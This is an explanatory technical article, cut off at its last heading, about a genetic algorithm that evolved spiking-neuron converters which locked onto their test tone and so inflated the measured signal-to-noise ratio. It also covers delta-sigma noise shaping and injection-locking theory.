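# Evolved solutions that score well through measurement artefacts

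## Genetic algorithms, test tones and signal-to-noise ratio

A genetic algorithm is an automatic design method modelled on natural selection. The program scores a population of candidate designs, then breeds the next population from the best by recombination and random change. Engineers use it to design circuits, robots, neural networks and computer programs when nobody knows how to calculate a good design directly. A formula called the fitness function (or objective function) turns each candidate's measured behaviour into a single score, which is the only guidance the search gets. A design with a better score leaves more descendants, however it got that score.

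A measurement artefact is a gain in a measured score that comes from how the score is measured rather than from the intended ability. In one case, engineers evolved a network of artificial neurons to work as an analogue-to-digital converter. The network oscillated in step with the test signal, which made it appear more precise than it was. Understanding this case requires some knowledge of the evolutionary search and of the signal-to-noise ratio, the number the search was improving.

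### How the search works

Mayr and Schüffny (2014), in *Applying Spiking Neural Nets to Noise Shaping*, describe a genetic algorithm in enough detail to follow it step by step. They used it to search for a weight matrix, which sets how strongly each neuron's pulses excite or inhibit every neuron in the network. They could simulate any given network and measure its performance, but they had no formula relating the weights to the performance, so an ordinary optimisation method would have had no slope to follow.

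The search started with ten subpopulations of 30 candidates, each a random table of weights between 0 and −0.2. (A negative weight is inhibitory: a pulse from one neuron delays the next pulse of another.) The program simulated each network and computed its fitness. Selection gave fitter candidates more chances to produce offspring. Crossover then combined two parents weight by weight. With a probability of 0.3, corresponding weights were either swapped or both replaced by their average. Mutation then changed single weights at random, at a rate of 0.004 per weight. The program scored the offspring and formed a new population from the best of them and the top 15 percent of the parents, which it copied unchanged. This copying, called elitism, protects a good design against an unlucky mutation. Every 20 generations, neighbouring subpopulations also exchanged some members. The cycle then began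 again with selection. Scores usually levelled off around the 400th generation, so Mayr and Schüffny ended the search at 500. Their longest run, of 1,200 generations, brought no appreciable further gain.

A run of 500 generations simulates well over 100,000 networks, and researchers see only the score for almost all of them.

Evolved designs often look odd, but that alone is no sign of an artefact, since a design can do its job in a way no engineer would have chosen. Mayr and Schüffny obtained both an artefact and working designs from nearly the same set-up. One fitness function produced the oscillating network, and a revised one produced networks whose weights no human had picked and which did keep noise away from the signal. Measuring the same ability in a different way can tell an artefact from a sound design, because an artefact's gain disappears without the particular measurement that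 produced it. A strange but sound converter, for example, stays precise when its input is speech instead of a test signal.

### Measuring a converter with a sine wave

An analogue-to-digital converter turns a continuously varying voltage into a stream of numbers. In the simplest converters, each output number corresponds to one input sample, and checking accuracy means comparing the two. Other converters produce each output from many earlier inputs, so only the complete input and output waveforms can be compared. A common measure of accuracy for these converters is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) for a sine-wave input, according to the textbook *Understanding Delta-Sigma Data Converters* (Pavan, Schreier and Temes, 2017).

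The engineer feeds the converter a test tone, a sine wave of known frequency and amplitude, and records the output. A Fourier transform splits the record into narrow frequency bins and gives the power in each. The power at the tone's frequency counts as signal. All the other power in the band of interest counts as noise. The SNR is the first divided by the second, in decibels:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀ (power at the tone's frequency ÷ remaining power in the band)

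Suppose the output has a power of 1 at the tone's frequency and a total power of 0.01 across the rest of the band. The ratio is 100, so the SNR is 20 dB. If the noise fell to 0.001, the SNR would be 30 dB. Each tenfold increase in the ratio adds 10 dB, and each doubling adds about 3 dB.

Schreier's lecture slides, *Introduction to Delta-Sigma ADCs*, recommend fitting a whole number of the tone's cycles into the record when measuring signal and noise power from a spectrum, because otherwise the tone's power leaks into bins where it would be mistaken for noise. The height of the peak gives the power of a sine wave, while noise spreads over all the bins. Doubling the record length therefore halves the noise in each bin without changing the total noise, so a tall peak over a low floor does not by itself prove a high SNR. The measured SNR also varies between records, with a standard deviation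 of about 1 dB at the record length Schreier recommends.

The procedure is valid only if the output power at the tone's frequency has come through from the input. The formula contains only two quantities, both properties of the output, and neither shows where the power came from. A box with its input wire cut and a small generator inside, producing a sine wave of power 1 at the right frequency over noise of 0.01, would also measure 20 dB, though it would transmit nothing. This is far-fetched for a converter that a person has designed, since the designer knows that the circuit contains no generator tuned to whatever frequency the tester chooses. A genetic algorithm gives no such guarantee, and the network that oscillated in step with its tone violated this condition.

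### Quantisation noise and the delta-sigma loop

A digital output has a limited number of levels, so the converter has to round. The rounding error is called quantisation noise. For a busy, rapidly varying signal, engineers treat it as random noise with a power of Δ²/12, where Δ is the distance between neighbouring levels. Adding levels reduces the noise but requires closely matched components, and Pavan and colleagues put the practical limit of this approach at about 12 bits.

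Sampling faster is another way to gain precision. A signal that occupies frequencies up to f_B needs at least 2f_B samples per second. The oversampling ratio (OSR) is the actual sampling rate divided by this minimum. If the rounding error spreads evenly over all frequencies up to half the sampling rate, doubling the rate leaves half as much of it in the signal's band, and a filter can remove the rest. Each doubling therefore improves the signal-to-noise ratio by only 3 dB.

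A delta-sigma modulator does much better by combining fast sampling with feedback. Pavan and colleagues explain the principle with a student who buys a $3.47 coffee every day, carries only $5 bills and keeps a running account because the shop has no change. If the debt, including that day's coffee, exceeds $2.50, the student pays $5, and otherwise nothing. On the first day the student pays $5 and is $1.53 ahead. On the second the debt is $1.94, so the student pays nothing. On the third it is $5.41, so the student pays $5 again. The running account never grows large, so the average payment approaches $3.47 even though each payment is either $0 or $5. In the electronic version, an integrator tracks the running balance and a coarse quantiser, often with only two levels, sets the payment. A feedback path subtracts each output from the next input.

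In symbols, if u is the input, v the output and e the rounding error at each step, the loop gives, apart from a possible delay of the input,

v[n] = u[n] + e[n] − e[n−1]

The input passes through unchanged, while the quantisation error appears only as the difference between its values at successive steps. This difference is close to zero for slow components of the error, so the noise nearly cancels at low frequencies, where the signal is, and grows at high frequencies. Using feedback to move quantisation noise out of the signal band is called noise shaping. It increases the total noise, but a filter can remove most of it.

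How much stays behind is a matter of one integral. Taking the difference of successive errors multiplies the noise power at angular frequency ω (in radians per sample) by 4 sin²(ω/2), which for small ω is close to ω². The signal's band runs from 0 to π/OSR. Integrating ω² over the band yields a cube, and the result is

in-band noise power = (π²/3) · σ² · OSR⁻³

where σ² is the power of the rounding error. Doubling the OSR thus cuts the noise by a factor of eight and raises the SNR by 9 dB. A tenfold OSR cuts it by a thousand, for 30 dB. The formula holds for a first-order modulator, one with a single integrator. It appears in the textbook of Pavan and colleagues and in Schreier's slides, and Razavi (2016), in *A Circuit for All Seasons*, derives the same dependence on the OSR. Saxena, also in lecture slides, writes it directly as a term of 30 · log₁₀(OSR) in the SNR.

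Real first-order loops follow the rule only roughly. For a two-level quantiser and the largest sine wave the converter can take, the formula predicts just under 60 dB at an OSR of 128, whereas Schreier's simulation gave 55 dB. Temes, Schreier and Silva (2005), in *The First-Order Delta-Sigma Modulator*, report the same 5 dB shortfall. The gap probably arises because the formula treats the rounding error as random noise, although in a simple loop the error depends on the input. This is clearest with a constant input, which makes the output settle into a repeating pattern made up of tones. For an input of one hundredth of full scale, Temes and colleagues find tones at multiples of 1/200 of the sampling rate, none of which are in the input. Such tones usually lower the SNR, because a tone counts as noise unless it falls exactly on the test frequency, where it counts as signal.

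### Neurons as converters

An integrate-and-fire neuron is a simple model of a nerve cell. It adds up its input over time, emits a brief pulse (a spike) when the sum reaches a threshold, and then resets. Its parts correspond closely to those of a first-order modulator. In *Neuronal Spike Generation Mechanism as an Oversampling, Noise-shaping A-to-D Converter*, Chklovskii and Soudry liken the spike mechanism to the two-level quantiser and the reset to the feedback. In a simulation with discrete time steps, the sum can overshoot the threshold, and resetting it to zero discards the excess. Matching the modulator then requires subtracting the threshold from the sum instead.

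Keeping the remainder gives the neuron a memory of its last error. Ávila Åkerberg and Chacron (2010), in *Noise Shaping in Neural Populations with Global Delayed Feedback*, compare two model neurons with randomly varying thresholds. One subtracts a fixed amount after every spike, so the remainder carries into the next interval and a longer-than-average gap between spikes tends to precede a shorter one. The other restarts from a random value unrelated to what came before. Both fire at the same average rate, but only the first neuron's noise falls to zero at the lowest frequencies. Living neurons seem to behave more like the first. Chklovskii and Soudry analysed recordings from ferret visual cortex, mouse olfactory cells and fruit-fly smell receptors, and found less low-frequency error than in an encoder that fires at random, and even less than in the integrate-and-fire model.

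A single neuron fires too slowly to make a good converter, so engineers use many in parallel and add up their spikes. If the neurons are independent, averaging N of them reduces the amplitude of the noise by a factor of √N. Adams, an engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices, proposed in *Spectral noise-shaping in integrate-and-fire neural networks* (1997) that connections between the neurons could reduce the noise further over a chosen range of frequencies. Mar, Chow and Gerstner tried this with inhibitory connections in *Noise-shaping in populations of coupled model neurons* (1999) and found that the improvement could exceed that from averaging alone.

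Spiridon and Gerstner (1999), in *Noise spectrum and signal transmission through a population of spiking neurons*, offer an intuitive explanation. When some neurons fire, they briefly silence the others. With many neurons silent, the inhibition fades and firing becomes likely again. The population's activity therefore fluctuates quickly around its average instead of drifting slowly, which shifts noise from low frequencies to high ones. With strong inhibition, the noise below 10 Hz could be a hundred times weaker than the noise at high frequency. A population can therefore carry signals faster than any of its neurons fires. In one simulation, 1,000 neurons spiking between 3 and 13 times per second transmitted a 40 Hz sine wave.

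In Spiridon and Gerstner's theory, inhibition weakens signal and noise by the same factor, so the SNR for a given input stays the same. But an inhibited network accepts a stronger input before its response distorts. *Effect of correlations on signal transmission in a population of spiking neurons* (Spiridon, Chow and Gerstner, 2000) shows this with a 20 Hz input that a network with excitatory connections distorts and an inhibitory one reproduces cleanly. When Spiridon and Gerstner adjusted the input so that the coupled and uncoupled networks had equal output amplitudes, the inhibitory network's SNR was about 3.5 times better. However, Ávila Åkerberg and Chacron cite earlier work in which neurons that already shape their own noise, by carrying over the remainder, transmitted more information with excitatory coupling.

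Mayr and Schüffny left the choice of coupling weights to their genetic algorithm. In their networks the combined spike rate of all the neurons plays the part of the sampling rate. The two sound networks they report reached these values for signals up to 1 kHz:

| | Slower network | Faster network |
|---|---|---|
| Mean firing rate per neuron | 2.14 kHz | 20.3 kHz |
| Oversampling ratio | 10.7 | 101.5 |
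| SNR | 22.1 dB | 52.9 dB |

The gain of 30.8 dB is equivalent to about 31.5 dB per tenfold increase in OSR. Mayr and Schüffny took 20 dB as the limit for a first-order system and concluded that evolution had gone well beyond it. The textbook value is 30 dB, which their networks barely exceed. They seem to have confused two slopes, since first-order noise rises by 20 dB for every tenfold increase in frequency, as Schreier's simulated spectrum shows, while the SNR rises by 30 dB for every tenfold increase in OSR. The comparison is only approximate anyway, because in the faster network the signal peak grew while the noise floor stayed the same, which is the reverse of what happens in an ordinary delta-sigma modulator.

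Spiridon and Gerstner warn that if inhibitory coupling is too strong, the neurons may begin to fire together, and the network then tends to oscillate at a frequency set by its own time constants.

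## The spiking network that locked onto its test tone

Mayr and Schüffny, engineers at the Technical University of Dresden, presented their experiment as *Noise Shaping in Spiking Neural Nets* at a circuits conference in Hiroshima in July 2004. A longer version appeared in a journal in 2005 and went online in 2014. They wanted to know whether automatically generated weights could make a group of mutually inhibiting neurons useful as a converter. In the conference abstract, they describe "beneficial as well as detrimental effects" of such weights. One detrimental effect was that the search strongly tended to produce networks that oscillated in step with the test tone.

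### The network and its score

The network's published figures imply that it has ten neurons. Ten neurons firing 2,140 times a second produce 21,400 spikes per second in total, which is 10.7 times the 2,000 samples per second that a 1 kHz signal requires. If each neuron can act on all ten, including itself, the network has 100 weights.

At a mutation rate of 0.004 per weight, an offspring has 0.4 mutated weights on average, and about two offspring in three have none. Most of the variety must therefore have come from the 300 random starting matrices and from the crossover that mixed and averaged them.

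Mayr and Schüffny set up the score so that lower is better. It has two terms, one for the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) and one for the firing rate. The SNR term shrinks as the ratio rises: a network at 22 dB contributes 0.95 to the score, and one at 40 dB would contribute 0.67. Both values lie on the curve

e^(−r/250)

where r is the ratio of signal to noise expressed as amplitudes, which is 12.6 at 22 dB and 100 at 40 dB. On this curve the first 22 dB lower the score by only about 0.05, while the next 18 dB lower it by 0.28. One more decibel is worth about 0.006 to a network at 22 dB and 0.03 to a network at 40 dB. A modest converter that improves a little hardly moves the score, whereas a network that jumps to a very high ratio by any means gains a great deal.

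The firing-rate term is meant to stop evolution from raising the SNR just by weakening the inhibition so that every neuron fires faster. The combined spike rate acts as the sampling rate, so faster firing would raise the SNR even if the weights were arranged no better.

As printed, though, the firing-rate term is a signed deviation, so missing the desired rate on one side raises the score and missing it on the other lowers it, with larger misses having larger effects. That cannot be the intention, and the absolute-value bars may have been left out of the printed formula by mistake. If the program contained the same error, the search could also have improved its score by shifting the firing rate in the favourable direction, without improving the SNR.

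### Twenty trials, twenty locked networks

Mayr and Schüffny ran the search 20 times, with well over 100,000 simulations per run, for a total of more than two million simulated networks. All 20 runs arrived at a state that they compare to a phase-locked loop, a circuit that adjusts its own oscillator until it runs in step with an incoming signal. In this state, the network generates its own oscillation in step with the input tone, and the SNR formula counts that oscillation as if it had come through from the input.

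The test gave every individual a tone of a different, randomly chosen frequency, an obvious precaution against a network that merely learns to produce the expected answer. A network with a fixed internal rhythm would have scored well only when the tone happened to match that rhythm, and its offspring would mostly have failed with their own tones. But a network that can shift its rhythm towards the incoming tone does well at every frequency within its range. The random frequencies therefore removed the simplest form of the artefact but left this more capable one, which looks more like a working converter because it has to respond to the input.

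All 20 trials ended the same way, which is the strongest part of the result. Each run began from its own random weights, so one odd network taking over a single population cannot explain the outcome. For this kind of network and this score, locking onto the test tone seems to have been the easiest solution for the search to find.

Mayr and Schüffny inferred the lock from the network's output spectra with and without an input signal. The spectrum without an input serves as a reference because it contains only what the network produces by itself. In the spectrum with the tone, the peak at 900 Hz sloped down gradually on both sides, forming what engineers call skirts. This indicated the lock, because a sine wave that has merely passed through a converter should appear as a narrow line above the noise.

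Skirts can also come from leakage, a harmless effect that gives the peak sloping sides when the tone's cycles do not fit the record exactly. Schreier shows that even a tone that fits occupies three bins if the engineer applies a Hann window, a common way of fading the record in and out at its ends. Randomly chosen test frequencies will generally not fit the record unless the program rounds them to ones that do, so leakage could have produced some of the slope at 900 Hz. A longer record would help to separate the two causes, because leakage narrows around the peak as the record grows, while the skirts of an unsteady oscillation keep their width in hertz.

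The evidence for the lock is thus good but indirect. The spectrum was characteristic of locking, and a remedy aimed at locking worked. Mayr and Schüffny give no SNR for the locked networks, so their results don't show whether the artefact added 5 dB or 30 dB, or how much of its advantage came from the SNR term and how much from the questionable firing-rate term. Power in the skirts counts as noise, except in the few bins assigned to the tone, so the oscillation must have been strong enough to outweigh that noise.

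### Rewarding neurons for firing at different rates

Mayr and Schüffny dealt with the problem by changing the score to reward networks whose neurons fire at clearly separate frequencies. The reasoning appears to be that a population can build up one strong oscillation only if its neurons keep to a common rhythm, which should be harder when their rates differ widely.

The exponent in the new formula must be negative. The search minimises the score, so the separation term has to shrink as the frequencies move apart. A positive exponent would favour networks whose neurons all fire at the same rate, which the revision was meant to prevent.

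The dissertation *Untersuchungen zur Implementierung von Bildverarbeitungsalgorithmen mittels pulsgekoppelter neuronaler Netze* (Mayr, 2014), submitted in Dresden in 2007, later added a constructive argument for keeping the neurons apart. It compares inhibitory coupling with time interleaving, in which several converters take turns sampling one signal. When a neuron has accumulated enough input to fire, its spike records that stretch of the signal. The inhibition sets the other neurons back, at least partly, so they begin work on the next stretch instead of recording the same one again.

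Mayr cites work on conventional converters in which the SNR rises in proportion to the number of channels, N, when they sample in turn, but only in proportion to √N when they sample independently. If all the neurons fire together, they sample the same moments repeatedly and miss what happens in between. A network with varied firing rates is therefore less likely to lock and more likely to divide the sampling well among its neurons.

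Still, the new term measures firing rates, and different rates are only a sign of the desired behaviour. Neurons can fire at different rates and remain coordinated, for example if one fires exactly twice for every spike of another. The term lowers the score of the particular lock that Mayr and Schüffny had observed, but it does not add the comparison between output and input that the SNR formula lacked.

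### How the repaired networks compare with a textbook converter

The revised objective produced the slower and the faster network in the earlier table. Their slope of about 31.5 dB per tenfold increase in the oversampling ratio (OSR) is close to the textbook value for first-order noise shaping, although Mayr and Schüffny thought they had gone well beyond it.

For a modulator of order L, roughly one with L integrators in its loop, Temes's *Intro to Delta Sigma Data Converters* gives the gain from doubling the OSR as 6L + 3 dB. A tenfold increase therefore gains about 20L + 10 dB, which is 30 dB for first order and 50 dB for second order. A slope of 31.5 dB corresponds to an order of 1.08. The small excess over 1 means little, because if each of the two SNR values has a random error of about 1 dB, as is typical for a spectrum of ordinary length, the slope between them is uncertain by about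 1.5 dB.

The absolute values tell the same story. For a first-order modulator with two output levels and the largest permissible sine wave, the textbook formula is approximately

SNR = 30 · log₁₀(OSR) − 3.4 dB

This predicts 27.5 dB at an OSR of 10.7 and 56.8 dB at 101.5. The evolved networks reached 22.1 and 52.9 dB, which is 5.4 and 3.9 dB lower. Schreier's simulated first-order modulator also falls about 5 dB short of its own prediction. The comparison is rough because the network adds up ten pulse trains and its input may not have been the largest it could take. But it suggests that the evolutionary search, after about a hundred thousand simulations, found weights that perform about as well as the simplest delta-sigma loop. A second-order loop does much better, reaching 86 dB in Schreier's simulation at an OSR of 128, compared with 55 dB for a first-order loop.

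Mayr and Schüffny come close to this assessment in their conclusion. They put the noise shaping at 30 dB per tenfold increase, concede that it falls far short of what ordinary modulators achieve, and name a higher order as the next goal. The claim to have beaten first-order shaping does not fit well with that passage.

The comparison does not reduce the difference between the locked and the repaired networks, because the repaired ones transmit their input, even if they are converters of ordinary quality. It does weaken the idea that the genetic algorithm found something beyond ordinary engineering once the artefact was removed.

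### How pulse length affects the measured spectrum

The measured spectrum could also be misleading because of the shape of the pulses. A neuron's output is a series of pulses, and a simulation has to give each one a duration. A rectangular pulse of duration T has no power at the frequency 1/T, so the spectrum of a train of equal pulses has a dip there regardless of the signal. Mayr and Schüffny call this a pseudofrequency and report both valleys and peaks around it.

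Recording only the leading edge of each pulse avoids the effect, and in practice it makes every pulse one time step long. But then the height of the spectrum depends on the time step. Mayr and Schüffny plotted the same output with steps of 10, 1 and 0.1 microseconds and got different amplitudes each time, because a pulse of fixed height that lasts a tenth as long has a tenth of the area. Signal and noise shrink by the same factor, so their ratio should stay the same, but the output can no longer be compared directly with the input.

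Their alternative was an accumulator that turns overlapping pulses into one longer pulse. At each time step, the program adds the number of neurons that are currently pulsing to a running total. It also subtracts 1 whenever the total is at least 1, and the output is high while the total is above the threshold. If three pulses overlap for ten steps, for example, the accumulator adds 30 units and subtracts them one per step, so the output stays high for about 30 steps. This turns a signal with many possible heights into one with two heights and a variable duration, much like the output of a delta-sigma modulator.

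In the example they show, this processing raised the SNR by 2 to 3 dB, mainly because the signal grew relative to the background noise. It did not remove the effects at 1/T, since an isolated pulse kept its original length. A second version therefore also changes the length of individual pulses, extending them when many neurons are active and shortening them when few are. A scaling constant controls how much the length changes. Mayr and Schüffny adjusted it for the best SNR and for similarity to a conventional modulator, while keeping the accumulator from overflowing.

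Processing that enlarges the output most when activity is already high makes the output grow faster than the input. Mayr's dissertation describes this processing in similar terms, as a progressive strengthening of pulses that arrive in quick succession. Such an expansion distorts a sine wave and creates harmonics at multiples of its frequency. With a 900 Hz test tone, the lowest harmonic is at 1,800 Hz, outside the 1 kHz band, so the SNR does not include it. With a 400 Hz tone, the first harmonic would be at 800 Hz and would count as noise. An SNR measured only near the top of the band can therefore overstate the converter's performance. The size of the distortion in these networks is an open question that measurements with several tones across the band would answer.

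### Doubts about an earlier chip

After their experience with locked networks, Mayr and Schüffny were also sceptical about an earlier microelectronic design based on the same idea of coupled, noise-shaping neurons, described in *Neuromorphic noise shaping in coupled neuron populations* (Marienborg, Lande and Høvin, 2002). A population locked to its test tone can show a tall peak over low noise without converting anything, so a good spectrum for one sine wave is weak evidence of noise shaping in any network of this type.

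Mayr and Schüffny also object to the measurement. They say the earlier work computed its spectra from only the leading edges of the pulses, so the amplitudes depended on the equipment's time resolution. This is a fair criticism of any claim about absolute signal or noise levels, but it matters much less for claims about their ratio. The objection would not by itself show that the neurons had locked.

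Marienborg (2007) had an opportunity to answer in *Neuromorphic Cochlear Implant*, a doctoral thesis submitted in Oslo in May 2007, two years after the journal version of the criticism. The thesis includes the 2002 paper, and its abstract presents the similarity between neurons and delta-sigma converters as fundamental to the work without mentioning the objection. Mayr's dissertation, submitted four months later, cites the chip as an example of how engineers have tried to use neural noise shaping and does not repeat the doubt. The disagreement seems to have lapsed without a decisive test. Measuring how the output amplitude follows the input amplitude would have been one way to settle it.

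### What became of the evolved weights

Mayr's dissertation describes the genetic-algorithm work but does not mention the locked networks or that 20 trials ended in this artefact. Its main criticisms concern biology: the optimisation is external to the network, the algorithm has no counterpart in the brain, and the weights stay fixed while the network runs. In the method's favour, it reports that evolved weights shaped noise better than random ones.

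The dissertation then replaces the genetic algorithm with spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a learning rule that changes the connection between two neurons according to the relative timing of their spikes. In a simulated network of 20 neurons with a 15 Hz sine wave as input, the weights moved from random starting values to between about 0.45 and 0.55. Mayr compared this network with one whose weights were fixed at random values in that range. The learning network had about 10 dB less noise at low frequencies, and its noise shaping extended to roughly 300 Hz instead of 100 to 150 Hz.

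The control shows that the range of the weights alone does not explain the improvement, but some details resemble the earlier problem. Mayr chose the learning rule partly because it tends to synchronise neurons and because other researchers had linked such correlation to a higher SNR, yet the genetic algorithm's revised objective had been designed to discourage a shared rhythm. Mayr also found that the input's frequency hardly affected the improvement as long as the input was periodic. Speech and most other signals of practical interest are not periodic in this sense. The learning network also produced harmonics of the input, which Mayr attributes to the input's influence on the weights. These details do not prove that the network locked onto its input, because the noise floor fell over a wide range, which is different from a single inflated peak. But the experiment does not establish that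 the benefit would carry over to an irregular input.

A later converter from the same group avoided the original problem by a different route. Mayr, Partzsch and colleagues (2014), in *Configurable analog-digital conversion using the neural engineering framework*, did not search for coupling weights at all. They applied 50 known input levels, recorded how fast each neuron fired at each level, and calculated the output weights that reproduced the known levels with the least squared error. If x is the input and x̂ the value reconstructed from the spikes, the calculation minimises

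Σ (x − x̂)²

over the 50 levels. The input appears in the formula, so an oscillation that the neurons generated for themselves would increase the error unless it matched the input in size as well as in timing.

The group also judged this converter by more than one number. The effective number of bits describes how much the output scatters when the input is constant. The integral nonlinearity describes how far the output strays from a straight line when the input rises slowly from one end of the range to the other, and Mayr and colleagues express it in bits too, with more bits meaning a straighter line. In circuit simulations they then damaged the converter deliberately, by shuffling the output weights among a third of the neurons:

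| | Intact | A third of the weights shuffled | A third of the neurons lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of bits | 7.97 | 7.98 | 7.64 |
| Linearity, in bits | 6.07 | 4.75 | 4.83 |

With shuffled weights, the converter gave wrong values over much of its range, but its effective number of bits did not fall. Mayr and colleagues explain that the affected neurons' spikes still helped average out the noise, even though they now contributed to the wrong value. Only the measurement with a rising input revealed the errors.

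## How an oscillator locks to a tone and raises the measured ratio

A weak outside signal can pull an oscillator to the signal's frequency if the two frequencies are close enough. Christiaan Huygens noticed this effect in the seventeenth century, when the pendulums of two clocks on the same wall began to move in unison. Engineers call it injection locking because the outside signal is injected into the oscillator's circuit. In *A Study of Locking Phenomena in Oscillators* (1946), Adler derived an equation for how the oscillator's phase changes over time. The equation shows how a device can have a high signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) while transmitting almost nothing.

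### Adler's equation

A simple electrical oscillator is a loop of a resonator and an amplifier. It can oscillate only at a frequency where the signal returns around the loop in phase with itself. Normally this is the resonator's own frequency, where the resonator adds no phase shift. Razavi's *A Study of Injection Pulling and Locking in Oscillators* (2003) uses this rule to explain locking. A tone injected into the loop combines with the circulating signal and shifts its phase by a small angle. The loop must then oscillate at a slightly different frequency, where the resonator's phase shift cancels that angle.

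Let θ be the oscillator's phase minus the tone's phase, and let k be the tone's amplitude divided by the oscillator's. A weak tone turns the phase by about k · sin θ radians. A resonator with frequency f₀ and quality factor Q shifts the phase by about 2Q · Δf/f₀ when it runs Δf away from f₀. (Q is high if the resonator loses little energy in each cycle.) Setting the two angles equal shows that the tone changes the oscillator's frequency by (f₀/2Q) · k · sin θ. The phase difference changes at the difference between the two frequencies, so

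dθ/dt = Δω − ω_L · sin θ

Here Δω is the detuning, the oscillator's undisturbed frequency minus the tone's, and ω_L is the lock range on either side, both in radians per second. In hertz, the lock range is

f_L = (f₀/2Q) · k

A 1,000 Hz oscillator with a Q of 10 will lock to a tone one tenth as strong as its oscillation if the tone is within 1,000/(2 × 10) × 0.1 = 5 Hz of the oscillator's frequency.

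The oscillator is locked when θ stays constant, which requires sin θ = Δω/ω_L. A sine cannot exceed 1, so a solution exists only if the detuning is no larger than the lock range. At a detuning of 3 Hz, sin θ is 0.6 and the oscillator settles 37° ahead of the tone. There is a second solution at 143°, but it is unstable because any small disturbance grows. At the edges of the range the two solutions merge at 90°. Near the centre of the range, phase errors decay with a time constant of 1/ω_L, or 32 milliseconds in this example, so a much shorter test would end before the oscillator had locked.

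Outside the locking range, the phase difference never settles. With a detuning of 6 Hz, it completes √(6² − 5²) ≈ 3.3 turns per second. In each turn it stays near 90° for a while, as if locked, then moves quickly through the rest. The output spectrum has a line at the tone's frequency and others spaced 3.3 Hz apart, mostly on one side of it. Razavi measured this behaviour, called injection pulling, in a 1 GHz oscillator on a chip. *Parametric oscillation, frequency mixing and injection locking of strongly coupled nanomechanical resonator* (2016) also reports evenly spaced lines from a tiny mechanical oscillator, although their positions did not follow the trend calculated from Adler's equation.

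The formula for the lock range is an approximation too. *A Lumped-Circuit Study of Basic Oscillator Behavior* (1970) reports ranges of about 100 MHz in oscillators running at 50 to 60 GHz, with an injected amplitude one hundredth of the oscillator's own, which implies a Q of about 5. The range was lopsided and not quite proportional to the injected voltage, and at one end the oscillator sometimes locked and unlocked at different frequencies. Lasers follow the same basic law, and the derivation for a ring laser in *Optical injection locking of white light cavity based superluminal lasers* (2026) contains the same sine relation. But semiconductor lasers generally have lopsided ranges, according to *Distributed Coherent Optical Computing via Injection-Locked Photonic Networks* (2026).

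The spiking network's behaviour is closer to injection locking than to the phase-locked loop Mayr and Schüffny compared it to. The tone went straight into the neurons' integrators, and the network had no phase detector or tuning control. A phase-locked loop has a separate detector that compares the oscillator's phase with the input's and produces a control signal to retune the oscillator. Its resonator can stay at resonance while the frequency changes, whereas injection locking forces the oscillator to run off resonance.

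### Why a narrow lock range would fail the random test

If the random test frequencies were spread evenly between 10 Hz and 1 kHz, the band in which Mayr and Schüffny measured noise, an oscillator that locks only to tones within 5 Hz of its own frequency would lock in about one test in a hundred. A lucky network might still have survived for a while, because the algorithm seems to have copied the best parents along with their old scores. But for locking to spread through a population, the range must be much wider.

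Electronic circuits can lock over a wide range of frequencies. *A Study of Injection Locking in Oscillators and Frequency Dividers* (Razavi and Razavi, 2023) describes an injection-locked circuit that operates from 26 to 63 GHz without tuning. Whether spiking neurons can do something similar depends largely on whether they leak.

In a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the accumulated sum x drains away at a rate σ while the input adds to it:

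dx/dt = −σx + I + A · sin(2πft)

I is a constant input and A the amplitude of the tone. The neuron fires when x reaches 1 and starts again from 0. Input that arrives just before a spike counts for more than earlier input, which has had time to drain away. The tone therefore advances or delays the next spike by an amount that depends on where in its cycle the neuron fires. Integrating over one cycle shows that a weak tone can hold the neuron to exactly one spike per cycle if

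|1/(1 − e^(−σ/f)) − I/σ| ≤ A / √(σ² + (2πf)²)

Suppose the leak has a time constant of 1 millisecond, the neuron fires at 1,000 Hz on its own, and the tone is a tenth as large as the constant input. The neuron then locks to any tone between about 972 and 1,026 Hz, a range roughly five times as wide as the resonator's.

Stronger tones can produce other locks, such as two spikes per cycle or three spikes every two cycles. *Example: Brette_2004*, from the documentation for the neuron simulator Brian 2, reproduces a published result for a leaky neuron with a sine-wave input. If the input falls in each cycle to a level too low to bring the neuron to threshold, the neuron locks in some ratio at almost every level of constant input. More detailed models of cortical cells differ greatly in how slow a rhythm they can lock to. In *Differential contributions of synaptic and intrinsic inhibitory currents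 to speech segmentation*, the most flexible model locked to rhythms as slow as 1.5 Hz even when the input was fairly weak, while the least flexible could not lock below 7 Hz.

However, the neurons in Mayr and Schüffny's network do not leak. The lock range above shrinks with σ and disappears when σ is zero. *On the interspike-intervals of periodically-driven integrate-and-fire models* (Marzantowicz and Signerska, 2013) gives the general rule that a non-leaky neuron's long-run firing rate equals its average input. A sine wave adds as much in one half-cycle as it removes in the other, so it can shift individual spikes but cannot change their average rate.

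Connecting the neurons doesn't remove this difficulty by itself. If each inhibitory pulse subtracts a fixed amount and nothing is lost at reset, every neuron's average rate equals its average outside input minus the average inhibition it receives. As long as all the neurons keep firing, these balances fix the rates regardless of the tone's frequency. For the frequency to matter, something in the simulation would have to break the balance, such as a reset that discards a small excess at the end of a time step, or a lower limit on the integrator that cancels some of the inhibition. Mayr and Schüffny do not mention such a limit, and with a time step of 10 microseconds the discarded excess would be only a few percent of the threshold.

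The firing rates raise another difficulty for Mayr and Schüffny's diagnosis. The objective function's target was an average of 2 kHz, about twice the frequency of the fastest test tone and 20 times that of a 100 Hz tone. *Oscillations and Spike Entrainment* explains that a neuron firing faster than its input may bunch several spikes into one half of each cycle without keeping them at fixed phases. The summed output then has a strong peak at the tone's frequency. If the bunching grows with the input, at least part of that peak is real transmission, and the diagnosis is too harsh.

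The first objective function did favour a common rhythm in one way. Besides the terms for SNR and average firing rate, the printed formula includes a penalty when the spread of the neurons' rates exceeds 20 percent of their mean. The slower of the two working networks has a spread of 39 percent and would have received a penalty of 0.38, which is substantial next to the 0.95 from its SNR term. The printed SNR term is 40/(SNR + 20), with the SNR in decibels, and the exponential curve given earlier agrees with it only at 22 and 40 dB. With the printed term, an extra decibel improves the score twice as much at 22 dB as at 40 dB, so even a modest false gain would have improved the score noticeably.

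The simulated neurons also had no internal noise apart from random starting values. Noise tends to break up synchrony. Adding noise to the model of balance-sensing neurons in *In vivo Conditions Induce Faithful Encoding of Stimuli by Reducing Nonlinear Synchronization* reduced the cells' tendency to oscillate at firing rates like those in a living animal.

Locking is thus a plausible explanation for all 20 trials, but Mayr and Schüffny did not demonstrate the mechanism. They report neither a lock range nor how the output changed with the strength of the tone.

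### Why the SNR rises

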